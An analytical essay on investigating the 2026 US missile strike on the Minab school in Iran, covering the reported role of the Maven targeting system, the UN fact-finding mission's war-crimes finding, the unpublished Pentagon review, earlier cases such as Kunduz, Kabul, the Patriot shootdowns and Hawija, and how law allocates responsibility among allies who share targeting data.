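Every kind of accountability depends on someone finding out what happened. A prosecutor has to know what an officer read before approving a strike, and a supplier can't correct a fault that nobody has traced. International law requires states to investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces. In 2019 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a Swiss centre for the study of humanitarian law, published guidelines for these investigations.

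The US missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 is the most serious case so far in which investigators suspect that AI played a part. More than nine months later, the US military had not published its findings.

### Steps of a sound investigation

Investigators should work in roughly this order:

1. Preserve the records. Someone has to freeze the audit record on the first day, along with a copy of every database entry as it stood at launch. A conscientious analyst who corrects a wrong entry the next morning destroys the evidence of what the reviewers saw.
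2. Establish what the weapon hit, who died and whether it landed where the crew aimed it. If it missed, the next questions are for engineers. If it landed on target, they are for the people who chose the target.
3. Rebuild each decision. For every person involved, investigators need to know what was on the screen, how long they had and what one more click would have shown them.
4. Separate causes from fault. A missing photograph may have caused a strike without anyone being to blame for its absence. Separate teams should handle the two questions where possible, as after military aircraft accidents.
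5. Publish the findings, leaving out only what would expose intelligence sources or help the enemy.
6. Discipline those at fault, compensate the victims and repair the process.

An army that starts by looking for a culprit tends to stop at the first careless person it finds. The investigators also need to be independent of the command that carried out the strike, since its officers are the most likely suspects.

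### What the missiles hit

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school during classes on the first morning of the war, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, CNN and other outlets. Iran has no Tomahawks. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, reconstructed nine impacts on the area in about 90 seconds and found that the school was the fourth building hit. The attackers therefore seem to have treated it as one of several aim points in the neighbouring naval compound. This may help explain the error, because a reviewer who checks that a compound is military may not check every building in it.

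Iranian prosecutors' final count is 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Teachers had begun calling parents to come and collect their children shortly before the strike, which is why parents were among the dead.

Other totals differ mainly in whom they include. Without the unborn child, the count is 155. This probably explains why Gritten (2026), in *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, gives a combined toll of at least 177 for Minab and a second strike, which killed 22 people at Lamerd. The total of 156 excludes three children whose remains nobody has found. Adding them brings the number of children to the upper end of the range of 120 to 123 in the World Socialist Web Site's *UN report finds “reasonable grounds” for US war crimes in missile strike* (2026).

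Some accounts give 157 deaths, one more than the prosecutors listed. In September, the head of Iran's forensic service said scientists could not identify one of the bodies. That body may be the extra death, but this is a guess.

Early death counts were higher. In March, *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) gave a figure of at least 165, and other counts reached 175. The count probably fell because forensic teams matched separate remains to the same person. In July, Iranian officials said DNA tests had traced 62 body fragments to 32 pupils. These differences do not affect whether the strike was lawful, but a state that owed compensation would need to identify every victim.

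### The chain of decisions

Most of what outsiders know about the decisions behind the strike comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. The evidence for each link in the chain varies a good deal:

| Link | What seems to have happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Change of use | A wall separated the school from the naval compound by October 2016 | Documented in satellite images |
| Database entry | US intelligence still listed the building as part of the compound | Reported from unnamed officials |
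| Analyst's note | An analyst left a note about the site in a tool that was not connected to the target database | Reported from unnamed officials |
| Warnings | Intelligence systems warned users that the information was out of date and needed checking | Reported from unnamed officials |
| Maven | The system recommended the site, and officers relied on it too heavily | Disputed |
| Civilian-harm specialists | The Pentagon had cut the staff who might have caught the error | Cuts documented; their effect on this strike reported from unnamed officials |
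| Approval | An officer with the necessary authority approved the strike | Name, time and evidence used not public |

The change of use was easy to see. Residents say the building was a military facility during the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s. It stood inside the compound's wall in 2013 and outside it by October 2016, with its own entrances and no military checkpoint. Satellite images show a football pitch by 2017, and by 2018 the walls were pink on the girls' side and blue on the boys'. The school also had a website.

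The compound next door may also have been a poor target. Minab's mayor says the soldiers had left the compound about 15 years earlier, but other accounts describe it as the headquarters of a naval brigade of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

The database entry is the best supported of the unofficial findings, because several news organisations have reported it. According to Orenstein, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US armed forces with intelligence on foreign militaries, had labelled the school a legitimate target because it had once been part of the naval base. US Central Command then fired on the coordinates in the agency's database.

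The entry's age alone should have prompted suspicion. Suppose a listed building has a 1% chance each year of changing its use. After ten years without a check, the chance that the entry is wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%. Among 1,000 entries of that age, about 96 would be wrong, compared with 10 among 1,000 entries checked a year ago. An army could use such an estimate to require a new image before striking any target whose entry is more than, say, two years old.

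If the report of the analyst's note is right, the government had the relevant information, but its system let someone record a doubt without any effect on the target list. The analyst should perhaps have pressed the point, but whoever ran the two tools without connecting them made the same failure likely for every other site. How much blame each deserves depends partly on when the analyst wrote the note and how clearly it identified a school, neither of which is public.

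CNN reported the warnings in July. They matter most for criminal law, because a reviewer who dismissed a warning knew of a risk and may have been reckless, while one who never saw a warning could plead an honest mistake of fact. A reviewer's blame also depends on how common the warnings were. If, for example, 900 of the 1,000 targets struck on the first day carried the same warning, reviewers had probably learned to ignore it, and much of the blame would fall on the people who let them go on working that way. Dismissing the warning would be far harder to excuse if only 20 targets carried it. Investigators can count how many did if the logs still exist.

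Civilian-harm specialists were absent because the Trump administration had made deep cuts to the programme meant to supply them. The Pentagon had planned the programme after the Kabul strike of 2021, intending to place specialists in its commands and open a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study past errors and spread the lessons. An inspector general concluded that the military no longer had "the people, tools or infrastructure" to comply with two federal laws that require it to keep a working policy on civilian casualties and to run the centre. Crust News reports that a resolution to impeach Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, notes that the Minab strike followed his move to repeal the military's civilian-protection requirements.

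A full team might not have saved the school. With 1,000 targets on the first day, a few specialists might not have reached this one, or might have trusted the same database. But checking for nearby schools and clinics was central to their work, and a single recent image would have shown the playground. Unlike with the other links, the officials responsible for this one are easy to identify, because ministers and senior officers ordered the cuts.

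Officials also told Bloomberg that President Trump asked for an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February, which left less time to compile the targets. If their account is accurate, people other than the officer who approved the strike helped set the pace that made careful review difficult.

US forces may have had one more chance to limit the harm. Iranian media began reporting at 1.47 p.m., more than two hours after the first impact, that a missile had hit a school. Forensic Architecture argues that US forces could have reassessed the target before they struck the area again, which one timeline puts at about 2.30 p.m. But witnesses say the second missile hit the school much earlier, soon after the principal had moved pupils to a prayer room. An investigator with the launch records could quickly settle the timing.

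### Human error or overreliance on Maven

In March, a press report based on unnamed sources blamed humans, not AI, for the strike. The early findings also suggested human fault, since a person had failed to update an entry and the software had passed on the outdated entry.

A September Bloomberg report with a different emphasis, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review, described a "cascade of preventable failures" that included overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary in a partisan newsletter, describes an AI targeting system doing work that used to take human analysts hours. The headline goes further than the text, which lists AI alongside flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and staff cuts.

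The two accounts are compatible, since overreliance is something people do, and an old entry causes no harm until someone relies on it. Suppose an analyst used to spend two hours on each site before it reached the target list, including time spent looking at a recent image. If Maven assembles the same file from the database in seconds, it makes no new mistake, but nobody looks at the image any more. One official could fairly attribute a resulting bad strike to human error in the data, and another to overreliance on AI.

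They would lead to different consequences, though. If the fault lay only in the entry, the Defense Intelligence Agency would discipline an analyst, correct its records and leave the targeting process as it was. If officers had let Maven replace the check, correcting one entry would achieve little, and the people who should answer would include those who designed the process, approved it and set its speed. What Maven actually displayed would show where to look:

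| If the logs show that Maven | The main questions are for |
|---|---|
| Displayed the old entry and nothing else | The agency that kept the database, and the officers who accepted it as verified |
| Gave the site a high priority without a recent image | The designers of the ranking, and the commanders who let it stand in for a check |
| Received a warning but did not display it | The supplier, the integrators and the testers who accepted the software |
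| Displayed the warning | The reviewers who dismissed it, and whoever set their workload |

The public evidence does not show which of these is right, or whether Claude, the language model Central Command was using within Maven, had any part in selecting the school. Bloomberg's account is stronger evidence of what the Pentagon's investigators think than the March report is, because its sources took part in the review and had months of evidence. But those sources are officials with reputations to protect. Commanders have an interest in blaming the AI, while the people who bought or sold the software have an interest in blaming humans.

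### The UN mission's finding

The most detailed outside judgement comes from the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the Human Rights Council set up in 2022 to investigate Iran's repression of protesters. Its report (A/HRC/63/61) appeared in mid-September 2026. The mission also accuses the Iranian government of crimes against humanity (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026), so the mission would be hard to dismiss as sympathetic to Tehran.

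News accounts describe the mission's findings differently, but both versions are correct. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) emphasises the intended target, saying that the US aimed a Tomahawk at a primary school. Jeyaretnam (2026), in *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says*, uses the name of the crime, "indiscriminate attacks".

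The mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a US war crime, namely "launching an indiscriminate attack" that harmed civilians or civilian property. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article on the news site Antiwar.com, quotes this wording. The mission did not accuse the United States of knowingly attacking a school.

Additional Protocol I defines indiscriminate attacks to include those "not directed at a specific military objective". This can be read to cover an attacker who fires at a building without properly checking what it is, even when a precise missile hits the building its crew selected. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, similarly summarises the finding as an indiscriminate attack that resulted from a reckless failure to verify the target.

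The protocol also treats disproportionate attacks as a kind of indiscriminate attack. This probably explains why Rona calls the strike on a sports complex in Lamerd disproportionate while Anzalone calls it indiscriminate. The United States denies carrying out that strike.

The mission concluded that the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". It reasoned that the school was the intended point of impact, so the missile had not gone astray and the deaths were not a side effect of an attack on the compound. It also considered the building "clearly identifiable" as a school, and the failure to update the database and check the target "beyond mere negligence".

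The last step is the weakest, because someone who misses something obvious without being aware of any risk is negligent, not reckless. The reported warnings would help to show that awareness if someone who could have stopped the strike saw them.

The mission also attributes awareness to "the US", which is enough to hold a state responsible but not to convict a person. Suppose the analyst who wrote the note knew about the school but not the strike, while the officer who approved the strike didn't know about the note. Together they had all the necessary knowledge, but neither knowingly took the risk. Rona, who earlier in the year thought the strike almost certainly breached the duty to take precautions, argues that the mission could have made a more convincing case for war crimes.

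Amnesty International (2026) had reached a similar but conditional view in March. It wrote that, under certain assumptions about what the attackers had failed to do, the strike would amount to recklessly launching an indiscriminate attack and would call for a war-crimes investigation.

The finding has few direct legal effects. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the mission cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports. The mission's report goes to the Human Rights Council for debate. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, the Rome Statute does not list indiscriminate attack as a separate crime, and the court's normal standard for criminal intent excludes recklessness. The finding is more useful as evidence that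 the United States breached its duty to take feasible precautions, which can be established without proving any individual guilty.

The US State Department said it did not consider the report credible, according to Crust News. The government could answer the mission in much more detail by publishing its own investigation.

### The Pentagon's unpublished report

Officials have told Bloomberg that Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Trump nevertheless said in March that the strike "was done by Iran". The New York Times then reported the preliminary finding about the database, and Hegseth promised a thorough investigation. Three officials told Reuters that the investigation was an inquiry under Army Regulation 15-6, an administrative procedure whose findings can support disciplinary action. By June, Trump was saying that "mistakes are made" and that nobody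 had done it on purpose.

In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, called the investigation complex and promised to publish the findings. Two months later, CNN reported a problem with the separate review that intelligence agencies normally carry out after such an error. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes this review as delayed, while Crust News writes that nobody ever ordered it. An official quoted by CNN said that Central Command had "locked down the investigation". Restricting access can protect evidence and witnesses, but it can also keep the people who maintain the database from learning what went wrong with it, so similar faulty entries may stay in use.

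Members of Congress have pressed for answers with little success. Six Democratic senators wrote to the Pentagon in March, and lawmakers demanded the findings again on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been almost finished for months. The report had still not appeared at the start of December.

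A government can have good reasons to delay such a report. The war was still going on, parts of the targeting process are secret, and early publication can prejudice a disciplinary hearing. None of these reasons depends on the date of an election. The Pentagon could also have published a few facts without risk, such as the entry's age and whether it had rechecked other entries that old. The rechecking mattered more to parents in other Iranian towns than to American voters.

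In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) called on the United States to publish its findings, discipline or prosecute those responsible and reform its procedures. It also called for a rule against basing targeting decisions solely on AI-generated recommendations. That rule might not have protected the school, because a decision based on a database entry, a Maven recommendation and a hurried officer's approval does not formally rest on AI alone, even if nobody in the chain has looked at the building.

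### Kunduz and Kabul

The US military has investigated comparable errors before, and it published more about them:

| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 42 | 10 | 156 |
| First US account | Possible "collateral damage" to a hospital near the target | A "righteous strike" on a terrorist | Iran was responsible |
| Time until findings | Just under seven months | About two months | None published after nine months |
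| Main findings | Human errors, poor procedures and failed equipment | Errors of execution, confirmation bias and poor communication | Officials cite flawed intelligence, old imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI |
| Legal conclusion | Some personnel broke the law of armed conflict, but no war crime | No breach of the law | Not published |
| Discipline | Sixteen people, none prosecuted | None | None announced |

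The gunship crew at Kunduz took off early, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites. Equipment failures kept them from receiving updates in flight. When their coordinates for the intended target led to an open field, they looked for a building that matched the target's description and settled on the hospital. Shortly before firing, they passed its position to their headquarters, which had the list of protected sites, but nobody there recognised it in time. Médecins Sans Frontières had given the military the hospital's coordinates days earlier.

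The Pentagon released a redacted report of some 3,000 pages in April 2016. The penalties included removal from command and letters of reprimand. The investigators held that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. This conclusion assumes that recklessness is not enough to make an attack a war crime. Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body that can investigate only if the states involved agree, but they did not agree.

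Drone crews followed a white Toyota through Kabul for about eight hours on 29 August 2021, three days after a bombing at the airport killed 13 US service members. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The crews mistook his errands for a bomber's movements, and a missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The US military defended the strike until New York Times journalists retraced Ahmadi's day and showed that the containers he had loaded probably held water.

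Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the case and called it an honest mistake. He found that the surveillance video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the missile launch, although a viewer would have had to look for it. In December 2021 the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone. Its main reform was the civilian-protection programme that the next administration cut.

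The law did not require prosecutions in either case, and an inquiry that punishes nobody can still be good if the mistake was reasonable and the army fixes the process. The analysis in the Kabul review comes fairly close to that standard. It identified confirmation bias and proposed giving someone in the strike cell the job of challenging the others' assumptions. But if no individual is at fault because the process failed, someone has to be responsible for the process. Neither inquiry led to a public penalty for the senior officials who had shaped that process.

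### What AI adds to an old pattern

Outdated target data led to deaths before armies used machine learning. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong address for it, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at the site it had left in 1996. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the location, but the strike went ahead. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and the United States paid $4.5 million to the victims.

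Apart from the death toll, the Kunduz strike closely resembles the one at Minab. In both cases, someone raised a doubt to no effect, and the correct information was available somewhere in the organisation but did not reach the people about to fire. It is therefore quite possible that US forces would have bombed the school even without AI.

AI makes such errors more likely to get through, because it increases the number of targets faster than people add checks. Suppose that 2% of the entries in a database are wrong. A staff that prepares 100 targets a day will pick two wrong ones on average, and if it has time to catch 90% of them, it will miss one about every five days. With software, the same staff prepares 1,000 targets a day from the same database, 20 of them wrong. If reviewers now catch only half of these, they miss ten a day, which leads to 50 times as many wrong strikes as before.

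Merging data can also remove the date from a record. If an entry from 2013 appears beside a drone image from that morning in the same colours, an officer could believe that the system had confirmed both that day.

The same technology could have caught the mistake, for example by detecting the new wall in satellite images or by searching for the website of a school at the listed address. Checking every old entry this way before a war would take computer time but few analysts. An army that has these tools and uses them only to find more targets will struggle to argue that checking its old targets was not feasible.

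## Allied operations with unequal technology

At Minab the United States controlled the missiles, the database and the targeting system, so its investigators could examine the whole process. In a coalition, one country may supply the target and another the aircraft. The country whose pilots drop the bomb may then have to answer for a strike without knowing how its ally chose the target.

### How knowledge and duty separate

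Suppose a large ally's decision-support system scores a warehouse 90 out of 100 as a possible drone workshop. The ally passes the coordinates and the score to a smaller partner whose aircraft are closer. The large ally's analysts know what data the model learned from, how often the model is wrong in that region and that this score rests mainly on phone records. The partner's commander knows none of this, but has to do everything feasible to verify the target before attacking. If the warehouse turns out to have been full of families, the partner's state will be the first to face questions, because it carried out the strike.

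The law does not require the commander to inspect a foreign model when that is impossible, but it is usually feasible to ask what the score is based on, send a drone or decline the mission. A commander who can only read the score has an unverified tip from a machine. Looking the building up in a shared database may not help, because the entry may have come from the large ally's model.

The partner may also keep its footage of the damage in its own archive. The engineers who maintain the model then never learn about the families, and the model may list a similar warehouse as a target.

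### Points of friction

Interoperability is the ability of allies to exchange information and operate together. It can fail because of small differences in software or terminology. One army's target file may record the date of the last image in a field that another army's software does not have, so the date disappears on import. An analyst in one country may write "probable" for any likelihood above 60%, while a reader in another takes it to mean 80%.

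To protect secrets, the United States shares its most sensitive intelligence mainly with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, its partners in the Five Eyes, and gives other allies a reduced version. Maven now has a tool that tracks the disclosure rules and automatically sends releasable material to partners' networks, which should get warnings to allies faster. But if the software cuts a sentence about nearby houses because it came from a secret source, the reader needs at least a mark showing that something is missing.

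Allies may also run different versions of a model. The Pentagon wants to field new commercial models within 30 days of release, while an ally bound by Additional Protocol I must do its own legal review of new targeting software. If a supplier issues a version every two months and the ally's review takes six months, the ally will be about three versions behind, and its pilots will receive targets from a version its lawyers have not approved.

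Governments also set national limits, called caveats, on what their forces may do in a coalition. An ally that allows no expected civilian deaths can't safely use a target list that another ally has filtered to a looser standard, unless the list gives the estimated civilian deaths for each target.

Allies' differing treaty obligations add to the difficulty. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, though it accepts many of the protocol's rules as customary law. Some differences have narrowed. For example, the protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual rejected this presumption until a 2023 revision moved it closer to the European position.

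The European Convention on Human Rights binds European allies but not the United States, and it lets victims' families bring cases to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2009 a German colonel near Kunduz, Afghanistan, ordered US aircraft to bomb two hijacked fuel tankers, and the strike killed many civilians. Although American pilots carried out the strike, the family that complained could take only Germany to the court. In 2021 the court held that the convention required Germany to investigate the strike, and found that it had done so adequately.

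### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot air-defence system that US forces took to Iraq in 2003 followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but it shows what can happen when one ally's software classifies another ally's aircraft.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot battery's computer displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The system sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, but the aircraft did not answer. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

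The British board of inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were much too broad. They covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. If the battery's crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

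Identification failed on both sides. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the Tornado's had a fault. The most likely cause was a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted form, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery. A complete power failure on the Tornado would have disabled both modes, though the board still thought the missing codes made the accident more likely.

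Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then detected the aircraft and decided that the "missile" was heading for it. Each report made the operators at the other sites "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two missiles fired. The official summary did not explain why the operators were wrong. If the batteries' software applied the same criteria to the same aircraft, their agreement was little better evidence than a single report.

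The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign, while the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles. The Patriots mistakenly shot down two coalition aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights. Because they engaged only 11 targets in total, those two mistakes made up 18% of their engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and calls it unacceptable. As with target lists, the share was high because real enemies were rare.

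The board also found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It described the Patriot's operation as largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control. The U.S. Army's December 2004 statement *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists satellite radios and better classification software among the improvements made since the war.

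Nobody faced discipline for either shootdown. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US investigators found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed the rules and had not been negligent. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to a failure in the Tornado's transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors. Five concerned the Patriot and its crew, and only one concerned the Tornado's equipment.

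The two countries gave the public different accounts, even though they had shared their evidence openly and the British board had statements from American witnesses. Britain could publish what it had found about the American system but could not order changes to it. It could modify its own aircraft, send its report to the US boards and ask its liaison officers at Central Command to follow up.

### The Hawija strike

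On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija, Iraq, where the Islamic State made car bombs. The building held far more explosives than the US-led coalition expected, and a huge secondary explosion wrecked the surrounding area. The Dutch government says at least 70 civilians died. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that interviewed survivors, counts at least 85.

In the bombing of Hawija, the Dutch depended on an ally's conclusions much as the user of a foreign model would, though there are no reports that AI was involved. The coalition developed and approved the target. The Dutch agreed to the strike after the United States advised that civilian casualties were unlikely at night, according to DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). A Dutch officer known as the red card holder could have refused.

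The Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025), an official inquiry known as the Sorgdrager commission after its chair, examined what the Dutch had known. The CIA, citing four human sources, had confirmed that the target was a car-bomb factory, but had also noted a risk of collateral damage because of the residential area next to it. This was Five Eyes material, so the red card holders never saw it. The Dutch defence ministry received the US investigation report in January 2016 with this passage blacked out, and first read the passage in a copy that the United States had released under its freedom of information law.

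The Sorgdrager commission did not think the Americans had deliberately kept the note from the Dutch, and found no sign that US planners had doubted the target. The planners had used the collateral damage estimates to choose lighter bombs. The commission was more critical of how well anyone had observed daily life around the factory. The coalition's target files did not consistently record how long anyone had watched a site. The file for another car-bomb factory, from a month later, listed 23 hours of video, but others gave no figure. Leaving out that figure would matter just as much if the file included an AI score.

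Dutch dependence was also partly a choice. The American plan for the coalition's air headquarters in Qatar included posts for a Dutch intelligence officer and a legal adviser. The Netherlands filled neither post, though Denmark placed both there. The Dutch ministry later told parliament that a legal adviser had helped decide on the strike, but the Sorgdrager commission found that this was untrue.

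The Dutch could have known without secret intelligence that people lived nearby. The International Organization for Migration had reported on displaced people in Hawija, and the Sorgdrager commission held that a well-prepared unit should have known that Iraqis live as well as work in such industrial zones. Airwars obtained Dutch documents showing that the red card holder knew before the strike that the damage might exceed the official estimate. It also learned that at least one other ally had refused the mission. If these findings are correct, the Netherlands lacked an important piece of intelligence but already had a reason to ask for more.

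The allies disagreed about what harm to civilians was acceptable. The Dutch chief of defence told members of parliament in 2017 that his forces would not strike if there was a chance of civilian casualties. Iraq's defence minister told the Sorgdrager commission that he would have approved the Hawija attack even if he had foreseen the result, because the target was so important.

Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* quotes a Dutch apology for "an error based on inaccurate intelligence". This phrase could mislead, because the intelligence was right that the building was a bomb factory but inadequate about how much the factory held and who lived around it. As at Barisha, a test that checked only whether the target was labelled correctly would have counted the result as a success.

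A Dutch strike in September 2015 is closer to an ordinary targeting error. Coalition intelligence had wrongly identified a family home as an Islamic State headquarters, and the strike killed civilians. The F-16 pilots had no indication that the information was wrong.

*Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2026), a letter the Dutch Ministry of Defence sent to parliament in February, reported that further work by the commission had confirmed that Dutch access to intelligence was structurally inadequate. The government still considers the strike lawful. A separate inquiry cleared the commander of the Dutch unit, who had phoned the ministry within hours of the strike to warn of possible civilian deaths. The remaining fault lies mostly with the officials who sent a unit to war without the staff to question its ally's targets, and with ministers who misinformed parliament.

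### When helping an ally is a breach

Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles, a state that aids or assists another state's wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and if the act would also be wrongful for it to commit. The International Court of Justice treated the rule as customary law in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. According to the commission's commentary, the help need not be essential to the act, but it must have contributed significantly.

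Lawyers disagree about what state of mind the article requires. Its text mentions only knowledge, but the commentary adds that the assisting state must intend to facilitate the wrongful conduct. On that reading, a state that shares a faulty target list would almost never be responsible, because it wants its ally to hit the right targets. If knowledge is enough, a state that keeps sharing the list after learning that its ally uses it unlawfully would be responsible. Carelessness is not enough on either reading. In a 2016 paper for Chatham House, Harriet Moynihan argued that wilful blindness could be enough, meaning that a state deliberately avoids learning the truth despite credible evidence.

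AI affects what a state can know in advance about an ally's breaches. A state that knows an ally's model is wrong about 5% of targets probably does not know of a wrongful act, since nobody can tell which strikes will be wrong and some of the errors may not be breaches. It can more readily know of a failure to take precautions, because an army can repeat that failure in the same way every day. If a liaison officer watches an ally's reviewers approve each target in 20 seconds without opening available footage, the officer's state arguably knows the circumstances of a breach before any strike kills someone.

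| What a state shares | Probably not responsible | Possibly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-generated target | It passes on a wrong target that it believes to be right | Its testers know that the model lists clinics as barracks, and it knows that the ally will strike without checking |
| A sensor feed | It streams drone video of a whole region and has no evidence of misuse | It has good evidence that the ally uses the video to attack civilians, and keeps streaming |
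| A base | It lets aircraft take off without knowing of any unlawful plan | It has read a plan for a strike in which the civilian deaths would clearly be excessive |

All the examples in the right-hand column are easier to establish if knowledge is enough than if the state must also intend the breach.

The rule that the act must be wrongful for both states matters when their treaties differ. Suppose a European ally uses US data in a strike that breaches the European Convention on Human Rights but no rule binding on the United States. Article 16 would not make the United States responsible. If US aircraft carried out the same strike from a European base, the United States would commit no breach for the host to assist, but the host's own conduct might still breach the convention.

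At Hawija, the Netherlands carried out the attack but knew less than the United States, which supplied the intelligence. If the strike was unlawful, the Netherlands would be the main wrongdoer and the United States would have assisted it. But a state whose officers plan or approve an attack also has its own duty to take precautions, and the coalition was under US operational command. It would probably be easier to hold the United States directly responsible for a failure in planning than to prove that it knowingly assisted a Dutch breach.

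The Geneva Conventions may set a lower threshold for responsibility. Their first article requires states to "ensure respect" for the conventions. The ICRC reads this as forbidding help that a state expects its ally to use for violations, whatever the state intends. The United States disputes that the article creates duties concerning other states' conduct.

Governments and courts have begun to apply these ideas to intelligence and bases. *Publication of the Review report on contributions of the MIVD to targeting* (2017), by CTIVD, which oversees the Dutch intelligence services, found that the rules for sharing targeting intelligence did not sufficiently address the risk of contributing to unlawful uses of force. In November 2025, CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered US attacks on them illegal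 and did not want to be complicit. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called CNN's report false.

The US air base at Ramstein in Germany relays signals to American drones. In July 2025, Germany's constitutional court rejected a complaint by two Yemenis whose relatives had died in a US drone strike. The court accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if its authority is sufficiently connected to the danger and there is a serious risk that an ally is systematically breaking international law. It did not find such a risk. Because the violations must be systematic, a single wrong strike or faulty model would probably not oblige Germany to act.

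### NATO's version of Maven

On 25 March 2025, NATO's communications agency and Palantir completed a deal for a version of Maven called MSS NATO. It is for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, and NATO planned to start using it within 30 days.

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability means, among other things, that people can switch a system off when it behaves in unintended ways. The principles are political commitments and do not give a member's commander the right to see how MSS NATO ranked a particular target. NATO also does not seem to have published error rates for the system. If a member's aircraft strike a target from MSS NATO, that member is still accountable for the attack.

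The purchase gives NATO's headquarters a tool similar to the American one, but a US headquarters can feed its Maven with secret American intelligence that it would not release to all 32 members. The two systems could therefore show different information about the same building. Britain is also building its own capability. In September 2025 it announced a partnership with Palantir on AI for military decisions and targeting, with projects worth up to £750 million over five years, an amount few smaller allies could afford.

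Other events in 2025 and 2026 exposed how unequal the partners are. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for several days during a political dispute, so a partner that had planned operations around American data could suddenly lose it. In January 2026, more than ten years after Hawija, the Sorgdrager commission recommended assessing whether Dutch military intelligence yet qualifies for more highly classified material. Policy has diverged too. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands joined a declaration on military AI, but the United States did not.

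### What allies could share

An ally can learn how often a model is wrong without seeing inside it. The owner could share its test results for each region and say when a new version changes them. The receiving ally could also run a blind test, which would not require the owner to reveal its training data. It might send the owner images of 500 buildings that it has already checked, including 50 schools and clinics, and count how many of the 50 the model lists as targets. If the model lists five, the ally knows that one protected building in ten may appear on its target lists.

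Under the Political Declaration on military AI, as West quotes it, only a state's own defence staff need to be able to audit its systems. Allies would have to write any wider access into the agreement under which they share the system.

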